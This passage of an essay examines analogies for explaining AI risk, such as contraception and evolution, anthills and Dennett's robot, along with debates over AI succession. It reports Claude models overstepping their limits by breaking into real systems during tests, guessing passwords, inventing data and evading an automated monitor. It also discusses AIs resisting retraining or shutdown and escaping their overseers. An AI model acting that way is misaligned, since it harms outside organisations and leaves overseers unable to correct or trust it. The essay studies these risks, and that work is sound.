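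Christiano has tried to define when a handover would be reasonable. In a 2018 essay on when unaligned AI would be morally valuable, he calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than take a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If the aligned AI's future is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, the gamble is worth:

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

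A good successor's future must therefore be worth more than 90% of what an aligned AI would achieve. Christiano guessed, with great uncertainty, that letting an unaligned AI flourish on its own terms would recover about 25% of the value lost by failing to align it, though he could imagine revising that to zero or to more than 90%. If his guess is right, a typical unaligned AI would fall well short of that threshold, but particular ones might exceed it.

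Christiano worries that compassionate people will confuse caring about an AI's welfare with being happy about whatever it chooses to do. An AI might be able to suffer, and so deserve kind treatment, but still want to fill the universe with something worthless. Developers may also learn to build AIs that attract sympathy. Christiano imagines an automated PepsiCo that seems more human than humans do, so that anyone who opposes giving it the universe looks like a moral monster.

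Christiano gives an example of an unaligned AI that might be a good successor, using a plan he calls implausible and later completely insane. People would simulate the Earth until evolution produced a civilization inside the computer, then show it the real world and hand over control. Nobody would have aligned these beings with human wishes, but they would come from much the same process as we do, so their values may be about as good as ours. Christiano is moved by the golden rule, since we would want the same chance in their position. To avoid rewarding ruthless civilizations, the simulators would test whether the civilization would make the same offer to another before handing over control.

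Evolution produced people who love music and help strangers, which is relevant evidence here because the successors evolved too. It is much weaker evidence about a language model whose training went wrong. A commenter objected that an AI you trust because it is nice is already aligned. The disagreement is partly about the word "aligned", because Christiano calls an AI aligned only if it is trying to do what its operators want.

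He would still choose an aligned AI over a good successor, because people could then take their time deciding whether to hand over control. He treats the good successor as a fallback in case alignment is too difficult. Carlsmith's answer to Faggella's question is broadly similar, judging by the title of his episode on Faggella's podcast, *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the "Successor"*.

### What happens to people alive now

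Page's accusation does not apply to Yudkowsky and Soares, who write in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* that creating machines that think and feel, only to enslave them, would be a betrayal. They would also find it dystopian for the future to be locked into the values of 21st-century humans.

Their first objection to successionism is to the killing itself. They say that wiping out humanity would be a grotesque tragedy whatever came afterwards, and that killing everyone who gets in the way of your vision of the future is how supervillains behave. This objection would apply even if the AI were conscious and blissfully happy.

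Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that it would be, or that it would leave room for anyone else who was. They compare the problem to the paradox of tolerance, in which a society that tolerates everything may hand power to people who tolerate nothing. They can imagine a diverse civilization one day welcoming, with safeguards, minds that care nothing for diversity, but they object to giving such a mind absolute power at the start. They also don't accept that the alternative is human rule forever, because humanity could stop, learn much more about minds and build superintelligence later.

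Barnett, who expects AIs to resemble us more closely, says in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that he would happily give unaligned AIs some control of the future, just as he would human children who don't share his exact values. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he suggests that people who see no value in unaligned AI are often picturing a paperclip maximizer, though his evidence is a Twitter poll he ran himself. If he is right, the doubts about consciousness and tolerance are much weaker. The objection to killing still stands, but it doesn't rule out the partial control he proposes.

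Nina Panickssery objects to AI replacing us even if nobody dies violently. In *Why I Am Not a Successionist*, she imagines chimps who raise llamas for meat. The llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilize the chimps and take over the planet. She contrasts this with our own evolution from chimps. (Humans and chimps share an ancestor, but this doesn't affect her point.) Sutton says that humans succeeded many predecessors, but some of those predecessors were our ancestors, while the llamas' takeover leaves the chimps with no descendants.

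Panickssery would rather see human descendants spread slowly across the planets than have a better AI civilization replace them, but she thinks it would be worth trying to create a worthy successor if human extinction were nearly inevitable. One commenter on *Alignment and Succession* feels no attachment to human descendants and expects humans living 10,000 years from now to be as foreign as any AI. They disagree about whom to care for, so no discovery about AI could settle the disagreement.

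### The successionist and the listener

The AI company researcher and the woman who has taken the pill for years might both say that an AI with aims of its own could be fine. He knows that humans, including him, would lose, and he accepts this because he thinks something human will survive in machines that learned from human writing. She was pleased about contraception and felt the same way about the AI before she had considered who would lose.

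Pointing out that humans now have evolution's role would tell the researcher nothing new. Hanson and Sutton even embrace the role and want us to be proud parents. A reply to the researcher has to address his reason, perhaps by asking why an AI that has read every human book would want to preserve what people loved in them. A reply to Hanson would need to address what counts as a descendant and why what natural selection favors should guide anyone. The argument with Faggella would be about consciousness and what makes experience valuable.

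The woman on the pill doesn't need any of these replies. A lecture on machine consciousness would rebut a position she doesn't hold, and might make her wonder whether liking contraception commits her to accepting human extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that most people don't raise successionist objections and just don't want a rogue AI to kill them, their families or their friends. Vox expects the average person to find the symposium's views repugnant. She very likely agrees, and only needs to see that she is among the people at risk in the AI case.

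A listener's passing approval could still become a firm belief. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that the risks of AI are painful to think about, and that people will be drawn to ideologies that relieve the pain by making humanity's replacement seem desirable, heroic or inevitable. A frightened listener might cling to the happy ending of the contraception story for the same reason. This wouldn't make the successionists wrong, since a comforting belief can be true, but it gives the speaker some reason to find out early what the listener thinks. The speaker could ask the listener how she would feel about an AI that killed her children in pursuit of its own aims. If she is horrified, she approved only of contraception. If she says it would depend on what the AI went on to do with the universe, she holds a philosophical position, and the speaker should respond with an argument about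 it.

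## Can the story be retold from the designer's side?

A listener who approves of contraception but would be horrified by an AI that killed her children needs to see that in the AI case she is in the designer's position, which evolution holds in the contraception case. A speaker can keep evolution in the story and try to show her this by telling her outright, describing what she would lose, using an example she likes less than contraception, or claiming less for the story from the start.

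### Putting the listener in evolution's place

A role swap moves the listener from the product's place to the designer's. A speaker might put it like this:

> We moved away from what evolution selected us for, and we're glad we did. But with AI we're in evolution's position, and an AI may care as little about our aims as we do about what evolution selected us for.

More often, speakers keep the listener in the human's position. One blog commenter wanted to explain how an AI could understand its makers' wishes and still ignore them. The commenter told readers that evolution designed them only to have as many surviving children as possible, then asked whether they planned their lives around that. The example distinguishes knowing a goal from wanting it, but readers answer as the AI rather than as its designer.

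The physicist Max Tegmark (2017), in *Friendly AI*, an excerpt from his book *Life 3.0*, partly swaps the roles. He says people use birth control to subvert their genes' goal because they feel loyal only to their own mix of emotional preferences and find the genes' goal "rather banal". The goal that developers program into a friendly AI "becomes the machine's genes", so human values take the genes' place. An AI that came to understand itself might find protecting those values as banal as people find compulsive reproduction, and look for loopholes.

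But Tegmark then puts the reader back in the position of the one who was designed. He asks you to imagine that ants built you as a robot much smarter than they are, and that you share their goals and help them build better anthills. He asks whether you would do that for the rest of your days or develop a taste for questions no ant could understand. He returns to the human side only in his last question, when he asks whether a superintelligent AI might find our goals as vapid as you find the ants'.

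By then most readers are probably pleased for the robot. A speaker could move them to the designer's side by asking them to imagine being one of the ants. Tegmark could draw on his earlier remarks in the excerpt that people don't think twice about flooding anthills to build hydroelectric dams, and that humanity shouldn't end up in the ants' position. But the ants flooded by the dam aren't the ants who built the robot. If they were, the reader would be both the designer and the one who gets hurt.

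Tegmark also describes a different failure from the one Soares and Yudkowsky usually have in mind. His AI learns human goals, adopts them and later outgrows them, while theirs never had those goals. Outgrowing is the riskier version to tell a sympathetic listener, because it makes abandoning the goals look like growing up. Tegmark compares it to adults losing interest in *Teletubbies*. In another of his examples, an AI told to maximize the number of souls that go to heaven discovers that there are no souls. A listener could reasonably conclude that such an AI knows better than its makers.

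The role swap lets the listener stay glad about contraception. It builds on her approval instead of challenging it, just as Soares built on Mounk's.

The word "we" is a weakness, however, because hardly any listeners develop AI. A listener who is told that she is now the designer may think of a few large companies, and she may feel no more loyalty to them than to her genes. An AI that escapes a company's control could even appeal to her. The speaker would probably do better to talk about people in general. The listener belongs on the designer's side because she will have to live with the result, whether or not she helped train the AI.

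### Saying what she would lose

If the speaker only asks the listener to imagine herself in evolution's position, she may still wonder what the problem is, because nobody in that position was hurt when people began using contraception.

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* addresses this with a comparison that has one term missing:

birth control : genetic fitness = ? : friendliness

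Yudkowsky and Soares don't say what an AI would put in the gap, but the human half of the comparison gives some guidance. Birth control keeps the pleasure of sex without the children. When an AI is friendly to its users, it gets a thumbs up and the users are better off. The missing invention would keep the thumbs up, or whatever the AI had come to want, and leave out the benefit to people. In a speaker's words:

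> Birth control lets us have sex without having children. A powerful AI might find a way to get whatever it likes about being friendly without doing anybody any good.

The supplement pairs birth control with the imaginary children who have no DNA, and the children suggest a different loss. Their parents still have someone to love, but of an improved kind. An AI might likewise keep someone to be friendly to, just not us. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, a January 2026 post that is hopeful about AI on the whole, gives the example of dogs that people have bred into superintelligence. The dogs might want owners so much that they build ideal ones, who love them and play with them more than any human could. In the process, they might ignore humanity, forcibly change it or kill it off. This example may suit a listener who tends to side with the product. Dogs are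 about as sympathetic as a product can be, but she would still be the owner they replaced.

Listeners can picture a specific loss, but they can also dispute it. When Patel imagined an AI that kept humans around because it needed their data, Yudkowsky objected that each extra detail makes such a scenario less likely. The same objection applies to superintelligent dogs and to an AI that fills data centres with messages of thanks. A speaker should therefore present any such scenario as an illustration of how things could go wrong, and say that nobody can predict the details.

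A speaker who doubts that AI would kill everyone could tell the story with a loss short of extinction. In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares consider the hope that some AIs might care about people a little, and they imagine one that uses nearly all the universe's resources for something pointless but keeps a few humans on a small preserve. Few listeners would want to live there, and even fewer would be among the humans kept. Yudkowsky and Soares expect much worse, but they think building AI would be a very bad plan even if the preserve were the likely result.

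### Choosing an example nobody admires

Another approach is to pick a human invention that listeners won't cheer for. Soares did this on Clearer Thinking. People evolved a taste for sugary and fatty food, he said, and it led their ancestors to eat healthily, until technology produced Oreos and Doritos. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, used ice cream and Doritos when it explained the book's argument to its readers. A short version might be:

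> Our ancestors' sweet tooth kept them fed. Ours sells Oreos.

Greenberg, the podcast's host, accepted the point immediately. He said people now make huge amounts of tasty food that makes them unhealthy and more likely to die, the opposite of what evolution had selected for. He didn't suggest that anyone should be proud of this.

But the harm he described falls on the people who eat the food, and they correspond to the AI in the analogy. A listener who applies the analogy consistently will expect an AI to harm itself, which is not much of a threat to her. She disapproves of junk food because it harms people, so she still sides with the product rather than the designer.

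*If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*, an October 2025 post by a reviewer with a background in social science and national security, found a further problem in responding to the book's example of sucralose. Evolution gave people a taste for sweetness because sweet food supplied energy, and people then invented sucralose, which is sweet but supplies none. The reviewer answered that evolution's final aim, if it had one, was reproduction rather than energy. Where food is plentiful, a sweet tooth leads to obesity, which harms health and fertility, so sucralose is "like a patch we designed that steers us closer to evolution's goals". The reviewer added that nobody starves from eating too much sucralose, and that people aren't grinding up dolphins to make more of it.

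The reviewer knew that this was not the intended lesson, but fairly complained that analogies "don't tell me where to stop". Sweetness is a proxy for energy, and energy matters to evolution only because it helps people survive and have children. An invention can break the connection between sweetness and energy and still help people have children. Contraception directly prevents people from having children, so it leaves much less room for this reply.

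| Example | Effect on fitness | Listeners' likely view | Who is worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraception | Usually lowers it | Approval | Nobody obvious |
| Junk food | Probably lowers it if it causes obesity | Mild disapproval | The people who eat it |
| Sucralose | May raise it | Little feeling either way | Nobody obvious |

Soares returned to birth control later in the podcast, for his two theories of early humans. Junk food would have worked poorly there, because someone who cares deeply about fitness might still eat too many Oreos out of weakness, whereas people who take the pill usually know it prevents pregnancy and want that. Junk food is a reasonable opening example for an audience that might object to contraception or be distracted by it, but the speaker will need a better one once somebody asks what people really want.

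### Claiming less for the story

All these versions still ask the listener to see the human case as a loss for someone. A speaker can drop that demand by using contraception only to show that training for a goal need not install it, and then arguing separately that the result would be bad:

> Contraception shows that selecting creatures for a goal doesn't guarantee that they will want it. Whether an AI with other goals would hurt us is a separate question, and here is why I think it would.

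Rob Bensinger of MIRI makes this argument in *A reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. The philosopher Will MacAskill had criticized the book's use of evolution in a short review. Bensinger answers that the analogy is meant only to illustrate that the link between what a process trains for and what a much smarter mind ends up wanting is complicated and depends on accidents. He says it is not an argument that humans will fail to align AI because evolution failed to align humans.

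He then makes the case without evolution, which leaves listeners no one to cheer for. Training for success tends to produce a mind with many internal drives whose balance happens to produce success. Today's AI systems show signs of this mix of drives, even when companies try hard to make them behave normally. The companies' fixes also seem to hide problems instead of removing their causes. For example, a model may follow the rules until its users switch to Portuguese.

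The narrower claim is also easier to accept. In his review, MacAskill called evolution a fine analogy for telling a layperson that you don't automatically get what you trained for, and a bad one for showing how hard alignment is. But he puts the risk from AI at 1–10%, depending on what one means by it, so a listener can agree about contraception and still be far from sharing the speaker's conclusion.

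Limiting the claim also works only if the audience notices the limit. One LessWrong reader argued that the book used evolution only to show that training has unpredictable effects, and relied on other premises to reach its conclusion. Another replied that very few readers would confidently interpret the book that way. A speaker who means only the narrow claim should probably say so before bringing up contraception.

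The separate argument about harm, such as Soares's about an AI's appetite for resources, then has to be convincing on its own. The semi-outsider review disputes Soares's argument with an example about mosquitoes. The reviewer is far more intelligent than the mosquitoes in the yard, dislikes them and could easily have them poisoned, but doesn't spray because that would also kill the butterflies and fireflies. A mind with several goals may hold back because they conflict. The book's answer is that an AI would want all the resources it can get if even one of its goals could never be fully satisfied. The reviewer thinks people hold back because their goals conflict, not because they have had enough.

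That argument is unresolved, but it does address AI. The story also loses some of its appeal, because the listener now has to follow a second argument that doesn't involve sex.

### What developers can do that evolution couldn't

A listener who accepts the designer's role may notice that it comes with much better tools than evolution had. Patel made this objection with his weak god, and MacAskill gives a fuller list in his review. Developers try to make AI behave well in new situations, whereas evolution wasn't trying to make creatures that would pursue fitness in unfamiliar environments. Developers can also watch a system in many settings, including some designed to make it fail. They can shape a single mind throughout its training, look inside it to a limited extent, and train it away from a general desire for power.

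Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks the human case provides no evidence about AI. One reason he gives in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* is that evolution could shape brains only indirectly, through the genome, while developers train the whole system. He also argues that each person's brain learns afresh during a single lifetime, so ancient and modern humans are the results of different training runs, not one system trained in the ancestral environment and then released into the modern one. Pope says a developer would repeat evolution's failure only by building a learner whose rewards make no reference to human values, giving it billions of times more optimization than the process that designed it, and leaving it unsupervised. He compares evolution to a carmaker whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, a failure that teaches other carmakers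 little.

*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* proposes dog breeders as a closer match for developers than evolution. Breeders choose which behaviour to reward and which surroundings their animals face. Many modern breeds rarely attack people unprovoked. Developers likewise choose the text a model learns from and the tasks that earn it reward.

People who raise this objection are thinking about how to keep AI on their side, so a speaker should take it as a sign that the role swap has worked, not as sympathy for the AI.

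The usual reply is that the developers' advantages may fail once a system is more capable than its overseers. Inspection is already difficult. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has written that people outside the field are often alarmed to learn that developers do not understand how their own systems work, though he also thought recent breakthroughs had put the field on the right track. *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* also finds hope in access to a model's weights, but sees a "huge gap" between having the weights and understanding them, and considers progress slow.

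Tests are limited in a different way, because a clever AI may see through a staged chance to take over, just as Soares's mock dictator knew he was being watched. A LessWrong commenter compared this to testing how somebody would behave as emperor of the galaxy. The person would not believe the scenario, so their response would tell the testers little.

Retraining depends on developers being able to find the problem and on the system letting them fix it. Soares said that when ChatGPT flattered users too much, OpenAI could not directly adjust the flattery. The company instructed the model to stop, which by his account largely failed. Developers can still withdraw a bad version, which evolution could never do, but a sufficiently capable AI might prevent that too. Tegmark describes a window for giving an AI our goals, between when it is "too dumb to get you" and "too smart to let you". He thought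 an AI might pass through the window in days or hours. That now looks too pessimistic, since for years models have been able to describe in detail what their developers want, and developers have still been able to retrain them, though this may not last.

Yudkowsky and Soares also dispute that direct training is purely an advantage. On another page of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that natural selection had to fit its instructions for a human into about 750 megabytes of DNA, which left no room for a complete guide to lying. Looking like a good friend helped people survive, and genes that made people genuine friends were a simple way to achieve that. Gradient descent, the method that adjusts an AI's weights during training, can store vast numbers of conversational patterns. It may therefore produce a system that acts like a friend in each situation without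 being one. Pope, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that developers have finer control over an AI system than evolution had over humans, but they disagree about whether this makes good values more likely.

Bensinger grants that engineers have many tools evolution lacked. He thinks these tools are very unlikely to be enough if companies race to build superintelligence, even if progress is gradual. MacAskill asks in reply how anyone could be so confident, given that researchers may have extra time and help from AI systems nearly as capable as people. The example of evolution can't settle this disagreement, because evolution never had the tools. A speaker who has just put the listener in the designer's place should bring up the tools himself and say what they depend on.

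### Before and after

The revised script below keeps contraception, because a listener can hardly reply that it served evolution's aim after all. It mentions the developers' tools last, since the listener has little reason to think of them until she is on the designer's side. A typical telling is:

> Evolution trained humans to spread their genes, and we invented contraception anyway. We're training AI to do what we want, and it may end up doing something else, just as we did.

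A better one might be:

> Evolution selected people for spreading their genes, but we came to want things like sex and love, and then we invented contraception. I'm glad we did, but it shows that training something for a goal may not make it want that goal. With AI, we're in evolution's place, and unlike evolution, we can get hurt. An AI trained to help people might want only the signs that they're pleased, and find a way to get those without us. If it were powerful enough, it could take the land and electricity we need to live. Developers can test an AI and retrain it, which evolution couldn't do with us, but that works only while the tests show what the AI wants and the AI can't stop the developers. Nobody knows how to guarantee that for an AI much smarter than we are.

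## Do other comparisons avoid the problem?

Instead of repairing the evolution story, a speaker can compare AI to something else. The replacement should put the listener on the side of the people an AI affects and show how training can produce goals that nobody intended. The contraception analogy explains unintended goals well, but it leads listeners to side with the humans, who represent the AI. Most of the popular alternatives put listeners on the right side but explain unintended goals poorly.

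### A highway over an anthill

In 2015, the physicist Stephen Hawking used the same image as Tegmark, of people flooding an anthill to build a dam. Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half* (2017) explains that the engineers don't care about the ants or even notice them, and that superintelligent computers with other priorities might treat us the same way. The neuroscientist Sam Harris also used ants in a TED talk a year later. Davey's *Sam Harris TED Talk* (2016) reports that he wanted to replace the popular picture of malicious robot armies with a comparison to how people treat ants, which we don't hate but harm when they get in our way.

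A forum member described in 2025 how the comparison had worked on their father. The member began with misaligned AI, the limits of current safety methods and the unintended effects of optimizing at scale. The father concluded that giving powerful tools to people with different values is risky but doesn't threaten humanity's existence. He had assumed the bad goals would be the users'. It helped when the member explained that an AI could pursue harmful goals of its own even if no human was malicious, and added that someone building a highway feels indifference, not hatred, toward the ants in its path.

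This is one conversation, as told by the person doing the persuading. The father heard the correction and the anthill together, so either could have changed his mind. But the anthill gave him a way to picture harm without malice, which the talk of optimization had not.

Strictly speaking, the listener is in the AI's role in the highway comparison too, because people build highways and ants don't. But this story has a victim. Without having to approve of anything, the listener can notice that she has never worried about the ants under a road, and then imagine being under one. She may well think a highway is worth an anthill, but she will find it hard to be pleased about a highway built over her.

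The ants didn't make the engineers, though, so the story doesn't show where an AI's goals come from. A sensible listener may reply that we should build an AI that likes ants. The speaker then has to explain why that is difficult, which is what the evolution story was meant to do. The forum member had covered some of this before bringing up the highway.

*Simpler explanations of AGI risk*, a forum post with a template for short conversations, uses a comparison similar to the anthill. It says we are going to make AI smarter than us, and by default it will treat us the way we treat the species we've accidentally eliminated. The author reports that some people don't need to hear more than that. Many listeners already regret those extinctions, so they bring at least a sense of loss to the AI case. But the template then calls AI something like a new species with its own goals, without explaining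 how training would produce those goals.

### Gorillas, and a chimpanzee in the house

The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the danger of losing power to a more intelligent species the gorilla problem. Information Matters explains it with mountain gorillas, which nearly went extinct in the 1980s. Conservationists have since brought their numbers up to around 1,000, but the gorillas' survival still depends on human decisions. The example illustrates loss of control well because gorillas can't correct or stop humans, even when humans treat them kindly. But an optimistic listener can hope that AIs will act like the conservationists. The speaker can reply that it would still be a disaster if only a thousand of the world's eight billion people survived.

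Taipei Times (2024) starts the story about 10 million years earlier, when the ancestors of gorillas gave rise to the human lineage by chance and so brought about their own marginalization. This comparison is closer to AI because the losing side produced the winning one. But it has the same problem as the contraception analogy. The listener exists only because of what those ancestors did, so she is unlikely to wish they had stopped it. The ancestors also didn't train anyone or have any aim for their descendants, so the comparison doesn't include an aim that went wrong.

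The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra has told a different story about apes, which came from an art podcast. People who raise a baby chimpanzee or a lion cub try to steer it in the right direction. The animal may be charming, but as an adult it could tear off their faces. Here the listener sides with the person who raised the animal and gets hurt. The story also resembles training, because years of careful upbringing fail to make the animal safe. But the chimpanzee's temper comes with its species and the owner only fails to remove it, whereas in the contraception story selection itself produced the desires that later undermined its result.

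### Humans who serve ants

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer supposes that ants had somehow got humans to do what ants want. He is mainly interested in whether people could give sensible instructions to an AI with options they can't imagine. Nobody can give a direct example of such an option, so he uses ants in place of people and writes a series of short memoirs by humans who serve them.

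In one memoir, the humans build bridges and spear anteaters but never develop science, so they don't know what to do when a disease wipes out whole colonies. In another, they have identified a deadly fungus, but they may only give the ants information, and ants can't understand infection. In a third, they may act on their knowledge only in ways that ants can recognize, so they can lead a sick ant away from the colony but can't develop an antifungal. A later memoir describes a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences, which debates what ants would want if they understood physics.

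One memoir does show an unintended goal. The humans get deep satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they cover much of the land with anteater farms and release the animals beside the colonies to spear them. Sometimes an anteater eats a lot of ants before the humans kill it. Conitzer says the ants, if they understood, would think this worse than having no humans at all. The satisfaction works like sex in the contraception story, because it once went along with protecting the ants and farming provides it without the protection.

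Conitzer's memoirs pose a similar problem for a speaker because humans narrate them. Conitzer warns that readers may lament the humans' subservience and take him to be arguing for the freedom of AI, a question he sets aside. One memoir describes planets full of human scientists who all work to protect the ants on Earth. He reminds readers that the scientists stand for AI, and that our special concern for other humans might mislead us about the scene. The narrators also speak in the first person and belong to the reader's own group, the two conditions under which Kaufman and Libby's readers identified most with a character.

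Conitzer deliberately leaves out how the ants brought all this about. A speaker could put the training in and tell the story from the anthill:

> Suppose you're an ant, and ants have trained people to protect them by making people feel wonderful whenever they kill an anteater. It works for years. Then people start breeding anteaters so they can kill more, and release them outside your nest.

### A robot to guard a sleeper

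In the 1980s, the philosopher Daniel Dennett described a thought experiment in which the reader is a robot's designer from the start. You want to experience the 25th century, and the only way is to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. The capsule needs power and protection for more than 400 years, and you can't assume that your descendants will care about it. A fixed installation couldn't move if somebody decided to build a freeway through it, so you build a giant robot and put the capsule inside.

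You will be unconscious, so the robot has to find energy, avoid danger and make its own plans. Other people may have built similar robots, and yours will have to compete or cooperate with them. It will form secondary goals, which may lead to projects lasting a century. Dennett says it may even act against your purposes, perhaps because another robot has persuaded it to put some other mission first.

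Nobody asleep inside this robot would cheer for its independence. The listener designed it, and she is also its cargo.

Dennett was arguing about meaning, however, rather than warning about AI. His opponents were philosophers who think that a machine's states have meaning only because of its makers' purposes, while human thoughts have meaning of their own. He then tells readers that they are robots too. He takes up Dawkins's picture of people as survival machines and says they can learn to ignore the goal they exist to serve. A speaker who follows Dennett this far returns to the contraception story, with the listener on the product's side again, so it is better to stop earlier, while the listener still imagines herself in the capsule.

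The original doesn't involve the kind of training that the warning about AI is about, either. You engineer the robot to put your safety first, and it goes wrong because of its later plans or the company it keeps. A speaker could change that:

> You can't foresee 400 years of dangers, so you train the robot by rewarding it whenever the capsule's gauges show a healthy sleeper. It passes every trial. A century after you fall asleep, it finds a way to keep the gauges steady without you.

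The robot version puts the listener in danger and shows how a proxy can stop tracking its original target. But the speaker made it up and decides what the robot does. The contraception story is evidence, though only of a single case, because humans really did invent contraception.

### The slow-witted aliens

Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. One night the stars begin to flicker, one every second, and people work out that the flickers encode pictures from a universe with different physics. A new picture arrives every ten years. After millennia, people realize that creatures with tentacles are trying to teach them to say "rock".

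People conclude that they live in a simulation run by aliens who are not very bright. The humans pretend to be stupid too, talk their way onto the aliens' internet and take control of machines in the aliens' world. The aliens never suspect anything. This takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans.

The humans stand for an AI and the aliens stand for us, but Yudkowsky tells the story as "we", so it is hard to read without wanting the humans to escape. Rational Animations' animated version, *That Alien Message* (2024), makes it even harder not to side with them. In the film, the aliens could switch the simulation off at any time, so the escape becomes self-defence. A listener who enjoys the film may conclude that an AI has every right to do the same.

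Yudkowsky's stated moral is about intelligence. He thinks even Einstein came nowhere near fully using the available evidence, and that a superintelligence could learn far more from far less. The story shows well how a faster mind might outwit its overseers before they noticed anything. It doesn't show training going wrong, because the aliens never train the humans to want anything.

| Comparison | Listener's likely sympathies | Does training produce the unwanted goal? | What it explains best |
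|---|---|---|---|
| Contraception | With the humans, who stand for AI | Yes, if natural selection counts as training | Training for a goal may not install it |
| Anthill | With the ants, once she imagines being one | No | Harm without malice |
| Gorillas | Pity for the gorillas, but no wish to undo humanity | No | Loss of control |
| Pet chimpanzee | With the owner | No, but upbringing fails to remove it | Good treatment doesn't guarantee safety |
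| Conitzer's memoirs | With the humans, who stand for AI | Only in the anteater farms | The difficulty of instructing a far smarter mind |
| Dennett's robot | With the sleeper, until the reader becomes a robot | Not in the original | Relying on something you can't supervise |
| *That Alien Message* | With the humans, who stand for AI | No | How a faster mind could outwit its overseers |

Once rewritten, the anteater farms and the sleeper's robot come closest to serving both purposes, but they require a listener who is willing to follow some science fiction. A speaker with less time could explain training in plain words before bringing up the anthill, as the forum member did.

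### Pointing to AI itself

A speaker could also skip the stories and describe something an AI system has done. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. In each test, the model's task was to retrieve secret information from a target machine. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

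Anthropic had disclosed three of the incidents in July and described them as closer to operational failures. The models kept calling the internet a simulation, and the company largely accepted that they believed this. It later changed its mind, mainly because of a model called Claude Mythos 5. Researchers reran parts of the incident involving that model and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm, but its behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, which saw the same evidence without the earlier history, were much more likely to recognize a real system.

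Anthropic concluded that its models had tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified carrying on, which it calls biased reasoning, and had been reckless about harm while pursuing the task. Its checks before release had not revealed a problem this severe.

This behaviour is plainly unintended, and the listener has little to celebrate because it affected real organizations. She might still excuse the models because the instructions were wrong about the internet, much as Anthropic's first account did. But excusing a model for a mistake doesn't mean being pleased that it escaped.

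The case also offers some evidence about training. Anthropic runs many of its training exercises in simulations, and it suspects that its models may therefore assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. In some exercises the intended solution was missing, and a model would occasionally guess passwords or invent data and justify this by saying the website was fake. Anthropic also deliberately trained a model to be more willing to exploit flaws in its scoring. In tests, that model carried out a simulated attack in 38% of runs, while the ordinary models never did. However, the company found no single root cause for the biased reasoning. Milder forms of it didn't become more common as training went on, so training doesn't seem to have rewarded it directly.

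The incidents are much weaker evidence that an AI will develop ambitions of its own. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned exercise, coordinated with each other or tried to hide what they had done. As far as anyone can tell, they were trying to complete the exercise. One model stopped as soon as it realized that its target was real, although reruns suggest that this was luck.

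Unlike evolution, developers could also respond. In a later simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic now thinks it was a mistake to remove some exercises that taught Mythos 5 to accept failure when a task was impossible. It expects current methods can fix these particular faults, but says nobody has solved the problem of making extremely powerful models reliably aligned. Such models might recognize tests or get around monitoring. One of Anthropic's automated monitors already had trouble with Mythos 5. It flagged about half of the model's actions when researchers removed the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could read that reasoning, which described everything as simulated.

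Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, had already argued that AI misbehaviour is less ominous than it looks. They complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book relies on parables where it should give evidence. The book's supplement does cite six kinds of real misbehaviour, including cheating on coding tasks and flattering users, as signs of alien drives. Barnett and his co-authors reply that all six are rare and recognizably human, and that developers have made models much more controllable by releasing them, then finding and fixing problems.

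The 2026 incidents partly support Barnett and colleagues, since people too often talk themselves into believing that a rule doesn't apply. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe, though only about 2% of them showed possible signs of internet access. The newer models also behave better. But Anthropic made its repairs after the models had broken into real systems, and that approach works only while people can notice and survive each failure. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in which AIs, like Microsoft, are hard to shut off but can't take over the world. If they are right, there will be time to learn from many more such incidents, but we can't tell from these incidents how long that period will last.

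### Why not a golden retriever?

Barnett (2024) had earlier objected to how people choose analogies about AI. In *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, he asks why Cotra picked a chimpanzee when a golden retriever would have been equally valid. He thinks a retriever would plausibly have undermined her thesis. In his view, the chimpanzee analogy can show that misalignment is logically possible, but it gives no reason to think it likely. He says the same about human evolution, and asks why people don't compare AI training to how a person learns within a lifetime.

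One commenter replied that the retriever is the more selective example, because people have domesticated only a tiny minority of species and took a long time over each. Barnett answered that hardly anyone breeds chimpanzees for good behaviour, whereas developers select AI systems for it. Another commenter pointed out that Barnett's picture of the future, with AIs "born directly into our society", makes readers think of children. Barnett said he had meant the picture to be evocative and had kept it separate from his argument. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, which he co-wrote, also uses comparisons, including one to a colleague whose homemade cookies might in theory be poisoned.

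The best reply is that an analogy should be judged by the point it makes. As a commenter observed, Shakespeare compared someone to a summer's day, and nobody objects that people and days are very different. One dangerous chimpanzee that was raised kindly refutes the claim that a kind upbringing will make any animal safe, however many gentle retrievers there are. But it is almost no evidence that an AI will probably turn on the people who made it, so Barnett is right to ask about the dog if that is the claim.

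The speaker can then ask why dogs are safer. People bred them over thousands of years and never had to control a dog more intelligent than its owner. AI developers work much faster and may build something smarter than themselves. By then the two sides are arguing about AI training, which is what Barnett wanted.

### When the mood misleads

Harris complained in his talk that most people seem unable to summon an appropriate emotional response to the dangers of AI. Trying to help them is not dishonest, and any story will evoke some feeling. Dropping the contraception analogy because listeners cheer for the humans removes a feeling that has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, while bringing in the chimpanzee for the sake of the torn faces adds one.

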